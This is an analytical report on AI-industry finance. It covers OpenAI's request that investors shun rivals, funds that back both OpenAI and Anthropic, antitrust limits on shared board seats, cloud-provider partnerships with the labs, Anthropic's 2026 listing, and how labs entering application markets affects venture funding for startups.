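In October 2024 OpenAI asked the investors in its $6.6 billion funding round not to back five other companies. Three of them trained their own models: Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI, and Safe Superintelligence, a lab started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The other two, Perplexity and Glean, sold applications that used OpenAI's models. Perplexity runs a search engine that writes an answer to each question, and Glean sells software that searches a company's own documents.

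Hu, Tong and Cai wrote in *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* that the inclusion of Perplexity and Glean suggested OpenAI planned to sell more tools to businesses and consumers. OpenAI did so, adding web search to ChatGPT at the end of October 2024. A year later, ChatGPT could also search a company's internal files.

### What OpenAI asked for

The request wasn't legally binding, and it exempted investments that OpenAI's backers had already made. The Information reported that investors faced no punishment for ignoring it, and that one who had invested a large sum said OpenAI's objection alone would not stop them from backing a rival. But OpenAI could favour loyal investors the next time it sold shares, and many funds wanted those shares.

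Musk, who was suing OpenAI, asked a federal court to bar any agreements "not to invest in OpenAI's competitors, such as xAI", according to a court document on Law360. Altman denied in a sworn declaration that he had told investors they could not buy into OpenAI if they also backed xAI, as Foretek reported in *Sam Altman Calls Musk's Claim Of Ban On Rivals 'False'* (2025). He acknowledged, however, that investors who received OpenAI's confidential information would stop receiving it if they took more than a passive stake in a competitor. The judge refused Musk's request in March 2025.

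Altman's denial is consistent with the earlier reports, which described a request, not a ban. The condition on confidential information may have mattered more than the request, because a fund would lose something by breaking it.

### Ninety-five shared investors

Many investors bought shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Sequoia Capital had backed OpenAI since 2021, and Altimeter Capital had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever. In February 2026 both firms were about to invest in Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026). By September at least 95 investors had put money into both labs, according to a PitchBook count in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026). OpenAI had roughly 230 investors, so about two in five also owned part of its main competitor. The count includes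 some who bought shares from employees or earlier investors and may never have dealt with the labs.

Venture firms used to treat backing two direct competitors as a conflict of interest. They usually bought a large stake in one young company, took a seat on its board and advised it. Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when Facebook went public in 2012, and Benchmark owned 11% of Uber in 2019.

The labs needed far more money than Facebook did. Facebook raised $2.4 billion before its listing, while Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion by September 2026 and OpenAI more than $180 billion. Few venture firms could buy 11% of either lab, and a firm that can afford only 1% gives up a lot by investing in only one. Karan Mehandru of Madrona Venture Group told the *New York Times* that few large funds want to say "We missed both."

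Some firms still asked for permission before investing in a competing lab. Sound Ventures, run by the talent manager Guy Oseary, already owned OpenAI shares when Anthropic's Dario Amodei visited Oseary's home in about 2023. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Sound got permission from both Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman before it invested in Anthropic.

### Funds that also own application companies

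A fund that owns two labs can expect at least one of them to do well, but owning a lab and one of the lab's startup customers is harder, because the lab can enter the startup's market.

According to The Information, by mid-2024 Sequoia owned shares in OpenAI, was joining a $6 billion round for xAI, and had led deals for the legal startup Harvey and the tooling company LangChain. It has since invested in Anthropic, which now sells Claude for Legal. Thrive Capital, a major backer of OpenAI, led Cursor's $900 million round in June 2025. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in both OpenAI and Cursor.

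An investor with a seat on a startup's board sees the startup's plans, costs and payments to each lab. If the investor also owns part of a lab, it may hear about the lab's unannounced products. Warning the startup that the lab is about to enter its market would break the lab's confidence, but if the investor says nothing, the startup may spend a year building something the lab will soon give away.

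The firm also has to decide which companies to help. Venture investors introduce their companies to customers and help them hire, and they decide whether to put in more money. If an investor becomes less helpful, a startup can't easily tell whether that's because the investor also owns a stake in a competing lab or because it has lost faith in the business.

The main defence of these holdings is that small stakes carry little influence, and the figures support this for the labs' own decisions. Lightspeed Venture Partners, Anthropic's largest financial investor, owns just over 2%, and only one investor, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, sits on Anthropic's board, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules; Menlo, Spark win big* (2026). A fund with 1% probably couldn't stop Anthropic from launching a legal product.

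The defence doesn't cover what the fund does at the startup, where it may own 15% and have a board seat. A small shareholder in a lab can still pass on what it learns from a startup, or put less effort into the startup to stay on good terms with the lab. It has more reason to do so while the lab is private, since the lab can choose who gets to buy shares. Anthropic lost much of that power when its shares began trading in November 2026, but OpenAI still has it.

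### Board seats and the law

Since 1914, Section 8 of the US Clayton Act has generally forbidden one person from serving on the boards of two competing companies. Under the Justice Department's broader reading, an investment firm may also break the law by sending a different partner to each board.

The department is investigating Andreessen Horowitz on that basis (Stan, *Andreessen Horowitz DOJ probe*, 2026). The firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz is a director of Databricks, and his partner Martin Casado is a director of Fivetran. Both companies help businesses collect and analyse data. *矽谷震撼彈* (張, 2026) reports that other venture investors were surprised, partly because the two companies did not compete when Andreessen Horowitz invested. Sequoia has a similar problem with the delivery companies DoorDash and Instacart. *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z* (Garfinkle,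 2026) cites an antitrust scholar who considers that arrangement likely illegal.

A startup that depends on a lab could easily end up competing with it while sharing an investor. When Spark led a round for Anthropic in 2023, Anthropic sold little besides its models. It has since launched products for programmers, lawyers and designers. If a Spark partner sat on the board of a company in one of those markets, that company and Anthropic would have become competitors without Spark doing anything.

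The department usually settles such cases by having a director resign from one of the boards. That removes the conflict but may leave the startup without its most experienced adviser just as a much larger company enters its market. 張 suggests that founders may therefore come to place less value on a famous investor's offer to join the board.

### How much protection a lab stake gives

Funds that own stakes in both a lab and a competing startup may hope that gains on the lab will offset losses on the startup. For example, a hypothetical venture firm owns 0.05% of a lab worth $1.5 trillion and 15% of a startup worth $2 billion. Its lab stake is worth $750 million and its startup stake $300 million. If the startup fails, the lab's value has to rise by 40%, or $600 billion, for the firm to break even.

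Taking over the startup's market could not produce anything like that. Even if all $2 billion of the startup's value passed to the lab, the firm would get back only $1 million of its $300 million.

Let a be the firm's share of the lab and b its share of the startup. Let G be the value the lab gains and L the value the startup loses. The firm comes out ahead if

**a × G > b × L**

Here b is 300 times a, so the lab must gain $300 for every $1 the startup loses. The table repeats the calculation for larger stakes in the lab. Menlo Ventures owns nearly 1.5% of Anthropic, and Amazon owns 14.6%.

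| Share of the invented lab | Value of the share | Investor's gain if the lab gains $2 billion | Rise in the lab's value that covers a $300 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $750 million | $1 million | 40% |
| 1.5% | $22.5 billion | $30 million | 1.3% |
| 14.6% | $219 billion | $292 million | 0.14% |

All three investors lose if value simply moves from the startup to the lab, so each has a financial reason to help the startup defend itself. But for an investor with 1.5% of the lab, a 1.3% rise in Anthropic's shares would have been enough to offset the loss of its stake in the startup, and the shares rose 17% on their first day of trading.

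A stake in the lab protects the investor only if the lab does well for other reasons at about the time the startup fails. This is plausible when a lab releases a much better model, because the same model can ruin several application companies and bring the lab new customers in many markets. It is less plausible when the lab gives away a tool to defend a market. In a price war between labs, the startup and the lab could both lose value.

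Ben Horowitz applied the idea of protection to everyone who owns shares. On the *All-In* podcast in October 2026, he said he expected strong demand for OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares when they went public, because the two labs threaten whatever people hold in the stock market and could disrupt almost any portfolio, according to 鲍 in *AI泡沫破了吗？*, which gives his words in Chinese translation. He was not talking about venture funds' own startups. His firm has invested in OpenAI, so it gains if people believe him.

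Ordinary shareholders also need a large holding in a lab to offset losses on software shares. Someone with $100,000 in software shares that fall by 17% loses $17,000. If lab shares rise by 20% over the same period, that person needs $85,000 of them to cover the loss. The lab's share price already reflects the success that buyers expect, so it rises only if the lab does better than that.

### Limited partners who own only the startup

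A venture firm manages several funds, each with its own limited partners, and may hold the lab in one fund and the startup in another. Menlo, for instance, raised $750 million for Anthropic shares through a separate vehicle because its existing fund was too small. Gains on those shares go to the investors in that vehicle.

Suppose the hypothetical firm holds its two stakes in separate funds, and its managers keep 20% of each fund's profit, a typical share. The startup stake cost $50 million and is the only investment in its fund. The startup then fails, and the lab stake gains $300 million.

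| Change in wealth ($ million) | Startup's fund | Lab's fund | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited partners | −250 | +240 | −10 |
| Managers | −50 | +60 | +10 |
| Total | −300 | +300 | 0 |

A university endowment that invested only in the startup's fund loses all it had there and gains nothing from the lab's success. The managers are $10 million better off because they share in each fund's profits but not in the loss of the $50 million that the startup's fund originally paid. The startup's founders and employees are in the same position as the endowment, but they usually have far less of their wealth elsewhere.

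An endowment can protect itself by investing in both funds, or now by buying Anthropic's shares on the stock market. It can also ask how the firm handles conflicts between its funds. But as a limited partner, it normally has no say in which company the managers help.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Google

The labs' corporate investors compete with them directly. In its annual report for the year to June 2024, Microsoft added OpenAI to its list of competitors in AI and in search and news advertising. By then it had promised OpenAI about $13 billion. Amazon and Google finance Anthropic and also sell their own models, Nova and Gemini.

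Amazon and Google own far larger stakes in Anthropic than any venture firm does. After Anthropic's listing, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to 财联社's *Anthropic创纪录IPO* (2026), a Chinese account based on the company's filings. The shares carry no votes, but both companies still have influence because Anthropic runs on their computers. Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over the coming years, and Google even more.

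In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its legal powers to obtain contracts and other documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. In return for their money, the cloud companies received shares, rights to some of the lab's revenue and, in some cases, exclusive or preferential treatment or a right to be consulted.

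The labs also had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services, which FTC staff call "circular spending". If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the lab spends $3 billion of it on that company's services, most of the cash comes back as sales, and the investor has less to lose if the lab fails. A smaller cloud firm might offer better prices and still lose the contract because it can't invest $4 billion in the lab.

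The FTC finding that matters most for competition is that the partnerships gave the cloud companies information others could not get, including details of the models, the labs' finances, and customers' usage and revenue. The FTC says the cloud companies may be able to use this information to build products that compete with their partners'. That would put the labs in much the same position as independent sellers on Amazon. The labs have similar information about their own customers, such as how much Cursor spends with them.

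The report gives no example of a cloud company doing this. It represents the views of FTC staff and takes no position on whether anyone broke the law. It also combines or disguises much of the evidence to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which of the three partnerships a term belongs to. The documents end in September 2024, before Amazon and Google invested most of what they have put into Anthropic.

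Shishene Jing, who worked on the study at the FTC, raised a different concern in a 2026 commentary for ProMarket: a company that earns enough from a competitor may stop competing hard against it. One of Jing's examples is SpaceX, which agreed in April 2026 to supply Anthropic with $45 billion of computing. SpaceX competes with Anthropic in models and coding tools. As a supplier, it could learn when Anthropic trains new models, or hold Anthropic back by limiting its capacity. Jing also says Nvidia, which owns shares in several labs, could send scarce chips to those labs first, but notes that no public evidence suggests it has. Jing owns shares in Nvidia and Microsoft.

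A hypothetical example suggests how much owning part of a competitor might soften competition. A customer moves $100 million of yearly spending from Gemini to Claude, and Google loses $40 million of profit. Anthropic spends $60 million of the new revenue on computing and buys half of it from Google, which makes a $9 million profit on the sale. Anthropic makes a profit of $20 million, and Google's 13.4% share of that is worth about $2.7 million. Google recovers less than a third of what it lost, so it would much prefer to keep the customer. The result would change if Anthropic bought nearly all its computing from Google, or if Google made very little profit on Gemini.

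### Labs that invest in startups

Labs also own shares in application companies. OpenAI announced a startup fund in 2021 with $100 million from Microsoft and other outside partners. The fund offered startups money and early access to new OpenAI systems, and its early investments included Harvey and Cursor.

The investments didn't tie either company to OpenAI's models or stop OpenAI from competing with Cursor through Codex. If the fund still held its Cursor shares in August 2026, it was paid in shares of SpaceX, which owns a competing lab.

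Owning a stake in a startup gives a lab one more reason to stay out of its market, since entering would reduce the value of the lab's shares as well as its API profit. This reason is usually weak because early investors usually end up with a small percentage. If a lab owned 5% of a $2 billion startup and destroyed it by entering its market, the lab would lose $100 million once, while the profit from entering might come in every year. If the lab invested through a fund and outside partners supplied the money, they would bear most of that loss and the lab very little.

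A startup that takes money from a lab's fund to get early access to the lab's models risks showing the lab how it uses them and which customers pay the most. The startup could ask the fund to keep this information from the lab's product teams, but it would struggle to check that the fund did.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement with Menlo. The two announced the $100 million Anthology Fund in July 2024, with Menlo supplying the money and Anthropic supplying credits for its Claude models. Menlo therefore picks startups that build on Claude while owning a far more valuable stake in Anthropic.

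### What investors gained from Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and began trading on November 19, 2026. The shares closed at $88.91 the next day. The values in the table are estimates from that week, when the price moved a lot.

| Investor | Amount invested | Share of Anthropic | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Over $1 billion | Nearly 1.5% | $20–25 billion |
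| Lightspeed | Over $3 billion | Over 2% | About $25 billion |
| Iconiq | $6.1 billion | – | Over $26 billion |
| Google | Over $20 billion | 13.4% | $158 billion |
| Amazon | $18 billion | 14.6% | $172 billion |

The figures for Amazon and Google, and the value of Iconiq's stake, come from 财联社. Most of the others come from VCCircle, and the $25 billion estimates for Menlo and Lightspeed come from Dina (2026), *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. The figures don't all use the same share price or share count, which may be why Iconiq's stake appears to be worth more than Lightspeed's even though Lightspeed owns more of the company.

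Returns on Anthropic depended heavily on when a firm invested. Menlo stood to make about 21 times its money at an expected valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to 金融界's *Anthropic上市在即，多家风投账面回报超10倍！* (2026), which puts the main venture firms' combined holdings at more than $100 billion. Sequoia turned Anthropic down at a lower valuation, first invested in early 2026 at $380 billion, and later helped lead a round at $965 billion. A dollar invested in that later round was worth about $1.55 at the listing price, before allowing for new shares.

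At least four venture firms stood to make ten times their money or more on Anthropic, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*, though these gains are on paper until the firms sell.

Application companies have also earned some investors large returns. The sales of Cursor to SpaceX and of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, to the payments company Stripe are together worth more than $8 billion to Andreessen Horowitz, according to The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza*. But Menlo's stake in Anthropic is worth $20 billion, more than twice as much. That would be enough to cover the loss of a $300 million stake in each of 66 startups like the one in the invented example.

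Menlo raised $3 billion in June 2026, the most in its 50-year history, largely because of its Anthropic investment, as Dina reported in *Menlo Ventures $3bn fund* (2026). The gains on shares Menlo bought earlier belong to the limited partners in its earlier funds. New limited partners who hope to repeat that success are backing a firm with billions at stake in Anthropic, and any application companies their money funds may have to compete with Anthropic.

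## Effects on venture funding for AI applications and tools

PitchBook's reports imply that OpenAI and Anthropic received about 53% of the venture money committed to US startups in the first half of 2026, and 61% of the money that went to AI companies. *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* (Stanford, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists rounds of $122 billion for OpenAI and of $30 billion and $65 billion for Anthropic, a total of $217 billion. *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026) puts the US total at $412.7 billion, of which $355.9 billion went to AI companies. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* cites PitchBook data to put the two labs' share of all US venture money at over 60%, but it may have used their share of the AI money.

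### A smaller share of a larger total

The two labs raised $58.5 billion in 2025, according to Crunchbase figures reported in TechBriefly (2026). US startups raised $319.2 billion in total that year, so startups other than the two labs raised about $261 billion, or $130 billion per half-year. In the first half of 2026, these other startups raised about $196 billion, roughly 50% more than their 2025 half-year average, even though their share of US venture funding fell from 82% to 47%. The comparison is approximate because the 2025 figures combine two databases.

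Some of the increase came from a few other very large rounds, such as $20 billion for Elon Musk's xAI and $16 billion for the driverless-car company Waymo. The table's last column leaves out rounds of $100 million or more, so it is closer to what an ordinary startup could raise. The table uses PitchBook's figures.

| Period | All US startups ($ billion) | AI companies | Other companies | Rounds under $100 million, AI and other |
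|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 166.2 | 70.6 | 95.6 | – |
| 2024 | 215.2 | 115.8 | 99.4 | about 94 |
| 2025 | 319.2 | 209.0 | 110.2 | about 106 |
| First half of 2026 | 412.7 | 355.9 | 56.8 | 51.4 |

Rounds under $100 million fell from 43.8% of US venture money in 2024 to 12.5% in the first half of 2026. They still raised about as much money as before, at roughly $47 billion per half-year in 2024, $53 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in 2026. Fortune (2026) calls venture capital "hyper-concentrated", which is true of each round size's share of the money.

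Some of the labs' money came from investors that would not have funded small software companies anyway, such as Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, which supplied most of OpenAI's round. Small rounds might still have grown faster if the labs had raised less. Venture firms' own fundraising has also become concentrated, with five firms receiving 73.1% of the money that limited partners committed in the first quarter of 2026. A startup that those firms reject therefore has fewer other investors to approach.

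Funding stayed high after the labs' largest rounds. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) gives a US total of $515.8 billion for the first nine months, which implies about $103 billion for the third quarter, compared with a quarterly average of $80 billion in 2025. But according to a KPMG report cited in *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (Financial News, 2026), investors were again putting billions into a small number of AI rounds.

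### Labs, applications and tools

Among the main funding reports, Crunchbase's come closest to dividing AI money into labs, application companies and tooling companies, because they count companies that build general models separately. Those companies raised $87 billion worldwide in 2025, up 180% from 2024, which implies about $31 billion that year. All other AI companies raised about $124 billion in 2025, up by about half from about $83 billion in 2024, but their share of AI funding fell from 73% to 59%. These other companies include makers of robots and chips, so the figures do not show how much of the growth went to applications.

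Subtracting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI from PitchBook's AI total for the first half of 2026 leaves about $119 billion for all other US AI companies. The categories in other reports are little help in dividing that sum further. The S&P Global data in James (2026), *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026*, count OpenAI and Anthropic as application companies. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts 2025 funding for generative AI firms at $35.3 billion, less than Crunchbase records for OpenAI and Anthropic alone. It also records $109.3 billion for AI firms in computing infrastructure and hosting, which may include some labs.

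James says that funding for AI startups other than model developers held steady in the second quarter of 2026, but investors were cautious because dominant companies were releasing competing products. PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) found that general-purpose AI platforms received far more money than products for a single industry, although the number of deals for single-industry products was accelerating.

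S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) reports that money is going to the largest labs and to young specialists in fields such as law, healthcare and coding. Companies that raised money in the 2024 boom are stuck between these two groups. Nine of the 14 generative AI startups that led the field in early 2024 have since stalled. Most of the 14 were developing their own models, though, so they mainly lost to OpenAI and Anthropic as direct competitors, and their decline is weaker evidence about startups that are the labs' customers.

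J.P. Morgan's Ginger Chambless, writing in the *Venture Monitor*, sees a similar split. Startups that are neither likely winners nor convincing AI companies often don't disclose the terms of their funding rounds. When terms are undisclosed, the valuation is often flat or lower, or investors get special protection in case the company later sells at a low price. Published valuations may therefore make this group look healthier than it is.

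### What valuations show

In 2026 the median AI company raising a Series B, usually its third or fourth round, was valued at $267 million before the new investment, compared with $134 million for other companies. But Stanford and colleagues report that the median AI company raised $45 million at this stage, only slightly more than the $40 million raised by the rest. Investors were paying about twice as much for a given share of an AI company. They probably would not pay this much if they generally expected the labs to take these companies' markets, though they may still fear this for particular products, which a median across all AI companies would not show.

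Older software companies look far worse. Startups that last raised money in 2021 have lost 68% of their value on average, according to PitchBook estimates in The Next Web's *AI is crushing startup valuations for companies that raised before ChatGPT existed*. More than 220 companies once worth over $1 billion have fallen below that mark, including 75 that sell software by subscription. In actual trades, shares in companies that last raised in 2021 sell at a 59.1% discount, according to *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026).

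AI can explain only part of this. Low interest rates had pushed valuations very high in 2021, and companies that did well afterwards often raised money again and left the group. The fallen companies also include the cosmetics brand Glossier, which faces little threat from AI labs.

### The search for a cause

No published study appears to compare venture funding in a product category before and after an AI lab entered it. Existing research on generative AI and startup funding covers related questions.

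Among venture firms that invest mainly in the industries generative AI affects most, initial funding rounds shrank by about 12% and the number of investments rose by about 8%, according to research described by UNC Kenan-Flagler, a business school. The total invested therefore fell by roughly 5%. Investors may be making more, smaller investments because they can't tell which startups will survive. Smaller rounds may also be enough because new startups need fewer employees.

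In *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?*, Impink and Langburd Wright (2025) found that startups aiming at broad markets raised roughly 30% more if they adopted generative AI within six months of its release. They suggest that AI may even hinder fundraising when competitors can easily copy the advantage it gives. This is consistent with the fear that AI labs will copy startups, but the competitor could equally be another startup.

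Cogliati (2025), in *AI as a Signal*, compares groups of startups before and after the 2017 invention of the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), and before and after the release of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's release made investors more interested in AI and also threatened companies like Jasper, so the second comparison mixes the two effects.

A lab's entry into a market does not always deter investors from backing startups there. Investors valued Harvey, a legal startup, at $8 billion in December 2025 and at $11 billion in March 2026, about two months after Anthropic released its legal plug-in. Cursor's valuation rose more than tenfold during 2025, the year Claude Code came out. But both companies led their markets, and a lab's launch could make investors abandon weaker startups and put more money into the leaders.

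A proper study would compare funding in a category that a lab entered with funding in a similar category that no lab had entered. In an invented example, annual funding for contract-review startups rises from $400 million to $500 million after a lab launches a competing product, while annual funding for building-permit software, which no lab sells, rises from $400 million to $700 million. If contract review would otherwise have grown as fast, the launch reduced its funding by $200 million a year, even though the total rose.

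Even this estimate could be wrong, because investors who leave contract review may put their money into permit software. If $100 million moved this way, both categories would have reached $600 million without the launch, and the true loss would be $100 million, half the estimate.

A study would also have to account for how the labs choose their markets. Amazon tended to enter product markets that were already doing well. If labs do the same, funding in those markets may keep rising despite their entry. Investors may also pull out before a launch they expect, as Android developers changed their plans before Google entered their markets. Funding measured just before the launch would then be too low to serve as a baseline.

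New models also make it hard to isolate the effect of a lab's product on funding, because they affect every category at once. Anthropic released its Cowork plug-ins in January 2026 without a new model, so researchers could compare the markets the plug-ins covered with markets they left out. They would need to count new companies and failures as well as dollars, and exclude rounds that investors had agreed to before the launch but announced after it.

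The number of new companies is hard to interpret too, because the labs' products make it cheaper to create a startup. According to Stanford and colleagues, people without programming skills can now build a first product with Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. PitchBook projects in one report that over 7,000 US companies will raise their first venture round in 2026, and in the other that over 10,000 will. Either total would exceed the record of 5,668, set in 2021. The number of new companies could therefore grow even if investors have become more wary of the market.

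### Tooling companies

A lab can give away a developer tool and still profit, because developers usually buy more tokens when AI applications are easier to build, whereas a tooling company has to charge for the software itself. The lab also benefits from good tools made by others, as follows from Farrell and Weiser's argument about complements, but it has less reason to welcome a tool that makes it easy to switch labs.

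In *OpenAI's 'Extinction Event' For Other AI Startups*, Palazzolo expected the announcements at OpenAI's first developer conference in 2023 to hurt some smaller startups. OpenAI went further in October 2025 with AgentKit, a set of tools for building and testing agents.

An agent builder lets a developer define the steps an agent should follow. A customer-service agent might read an email, search the company's refund rules, draft a reply, and ask an employee to approve any refund above $100. LangChain's software lets developers define these steps in code, while AgentKit let them connect boxes on a screen. The search step can use OpenAI's built-in document search, which competes with companies that sell databases for this purpose.

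Evaluation tools check whether the agent works. The developer might collect 200 old emails, run the agent on all of them, and have people or another model grade the replies. After changing the instructions or the model, the developer repeats the test and compares the scores. These tools usually record each step as well, which helps the developer find the step that caused a bad reply. AgentKit offered both functions and could also test other companies' models. Still, a company choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic may not want either of them to run the test.

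LangChain's valuation has risen despite this competition, from about $200 million in early 2024 to $1.25 billion in October 2025. The company announced the higher valuation two weeks after AgentKit came out, but the press had reported talks at about that price in July, so the round does not show that investors had dismissed AgentKit as a threat.

In August 2025 Anthropic hired the three founders and most of the staff of Humanloop, which sold evaluation tools, but did not buy its software. Humanloop closed the product the following month. OpenAI bought Rockset, a database company, in June 2024 to improve its search, and Rockset's customers had until the end of September to move elsewhere. A company that chooses an independent tool to avoid relying on one lab can therefore lose that tool when a lab buys the vendor or hires its team.

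Open-source tools carry less of this risk. In December 2025, Anthropic bought Bun, which makes software for running JavaScript programs, because Claude Code depended on it. Bun's code remained free for anyone to use and change, so its users did not have to switch to another tool.

Investors can do well when a lab buys a startup, but they may receive little if the lab only hires the startup's staff. S&P Global counted 13 acquisitions by OpenAI and two by Anthropic up to February 2026. Several of OpenAI's were outside developer tools, including its $5 billion purchase of the hardware maker io Products.

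Tools that reduce customers' dependence on the labs may have better prospects. Baseten, which runs models, including open-weight ones, for other companies, raised at least $1 billion in a single round in the second quarter of 2026, according to Stanford and colleagues. It gains business when companies stop buying from a lab's API, so it could benefit from the distrust that labs create by entering their customers' markets.

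### What investors ask for now

Nisha Dua of BBG Ventures, interviewed in the *Venture Monitor*, says many venture funds are investing in a "commodity middle" of general AI products, narrow tools and wrappers. J.P. Morgan's Devin Thomas sees strong demand from buyers for startups with private data. Monasterio also lists physical assets, network effects and customers' trust as defences. Investors also ask who controls the customer's workflow, who is responsible for mistakes, whether a regulator must approve the product, and whether the startup can switch labs. Each of these defences has limits.

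Cursor's private records of how programmers used its suggestions gave it only a limited defence because Anthropic could collect similar records through Claude Code. A lab would find it harder to collect insurance claims or medical histories, but these usually belong to the insurer or hospital, which can share them with a lab as well as with a startup.

Abridge shows how a startup can be part of a workflow without controlling it. Its software listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes, which then go into the hospital's record system, often one made by Epic. In August 2025 Epic announced its own note-writing tool, built with Microsoft's technology. The main threat to Abridge's place in the workflow thus came from the owner of the record system rather than an AI lab.

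Intercom charges 99 cents each time Fin, its customer-service agent, resolves a customer's problem, whereas a lab charges for API tokens whether or not they help. Suppose each conversation costs Intercom 30 cents. If Fin resolves 60% of them, each success costs 50 cents and Intercom keeps 49 cents. If it resolves 30%, each success costs $1 and Intercom loses a cent. Intercom's clients like this arrangement because Intercom bears the risk. A lab could offer the same terms, but it would need to know the work well enough to predict how often its agent would fail.

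Approval from a regulator can keep competitors out for a while. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised software from Viz.ai that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans and alerts a specialist. A general chatbot can't legally do this job just because its model has improved. But the decision also created a new category of device, so later products, including those from AI labs, can use a quicker route to authorisation if they are shown to be substantially equivalent to an existing device.

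Waymo operates a fleet of driverless cars, a physical asset that no software update can reproduce. Such a fleet is expensive, as Waymo's $16 billion round shows, and few startups could raise that much. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, which also owns Google DeepMind. Physical assets offer less protection against a lab whose owner can afford to buy them too.

Spellbook can switch model suppliers, as its shift towards OpenAI showed. This protected its supply of models but did not stop Anthropic from selling to the same lawyers.

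### The case for the labs and the case for specialists

Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures told the podcast *The Peel* in October 2026 that models are central to the AI economy and that every application is built around them. He thinks companies will pay for the best product, and that developers start with the strongest model and look for savings only once a product has grown. He guesses that open-weight models will take 20% to 30% of the market. Menlo has a large stake in Anthropic, which gains value if customers keep paying for the best models.

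Murphy's argument explains why the labs could keep most of the revenue from models. Monasterio expects the labs to spread into nearly all kinds of software. He writes that some startups' products are so thin that a lab's model could rebuild them from a single prompt, now or within six months. Cheaper models won't protect these startups, because they also make it cheaper for a lab to offer the same product. The Cowork plug-ins fit his prediction because they adapted one general agent to many kinds of work, which a lab can do without building a separate company for each profession.

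S&P Global says general models are becoming harder to tell apart, which pushes investors towards products for a single industry. This is the best argument for specialists, because if several models can do a job equally well, a specialist can buy the cheapest, and the profit goes to whoever has the customer. Axios reported that the US technology industry suddenly became enthusiastic about open-weight models after Moonshot released its cheap Kimi K3, and described this as a threat to OpenAI's and Anthropic's dominance. Monasterio, whose company Kalepa is itself a specialist, also expects specialists with rare data or their customers' trust to survive.

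Some small-fund investors are backing specialists too. Rick Zullo of Equal Ventures invests in startups in energy, insurance, retail and supply chains. He wants some of them to earn enough cash to survive without more venture money, so that they can outlast a period when investors fear the labs. Zullo and Dua both need limited partners to believe that good investments exist outside the labs, since their funds are too small to buy a large stake in one.

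The two arguments differ mainly over how long the best model will stay clearly better than the alternatives. A lab with a large lead could charge its customers more and sell better applications than theirs. If the lead were small, the lab would have to compete on price or convenience, and specialists could buy a comparable model elsewhere.

The largest venture firms are investing in both labs and specialists. By June 11, 2026, Andreessen Horowitz had made 74 early-stage investments that year, and General Catalyst, Lightspeed and Sequoia had together made another 104. These investments commit the firms to very little, so they are weak evidence of confidence in young companies. Stanford and colleagues calculate that if a $10 million investment returned 50 times its cost, the resulting $500 million would equal only about 3% of the money Andreessen Horowitz had raised that year. Such firms make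 small early investments partly to find the few companies in which they will later want to invest far more, and they can do that even if they expect most of the startups to lose to a lab.
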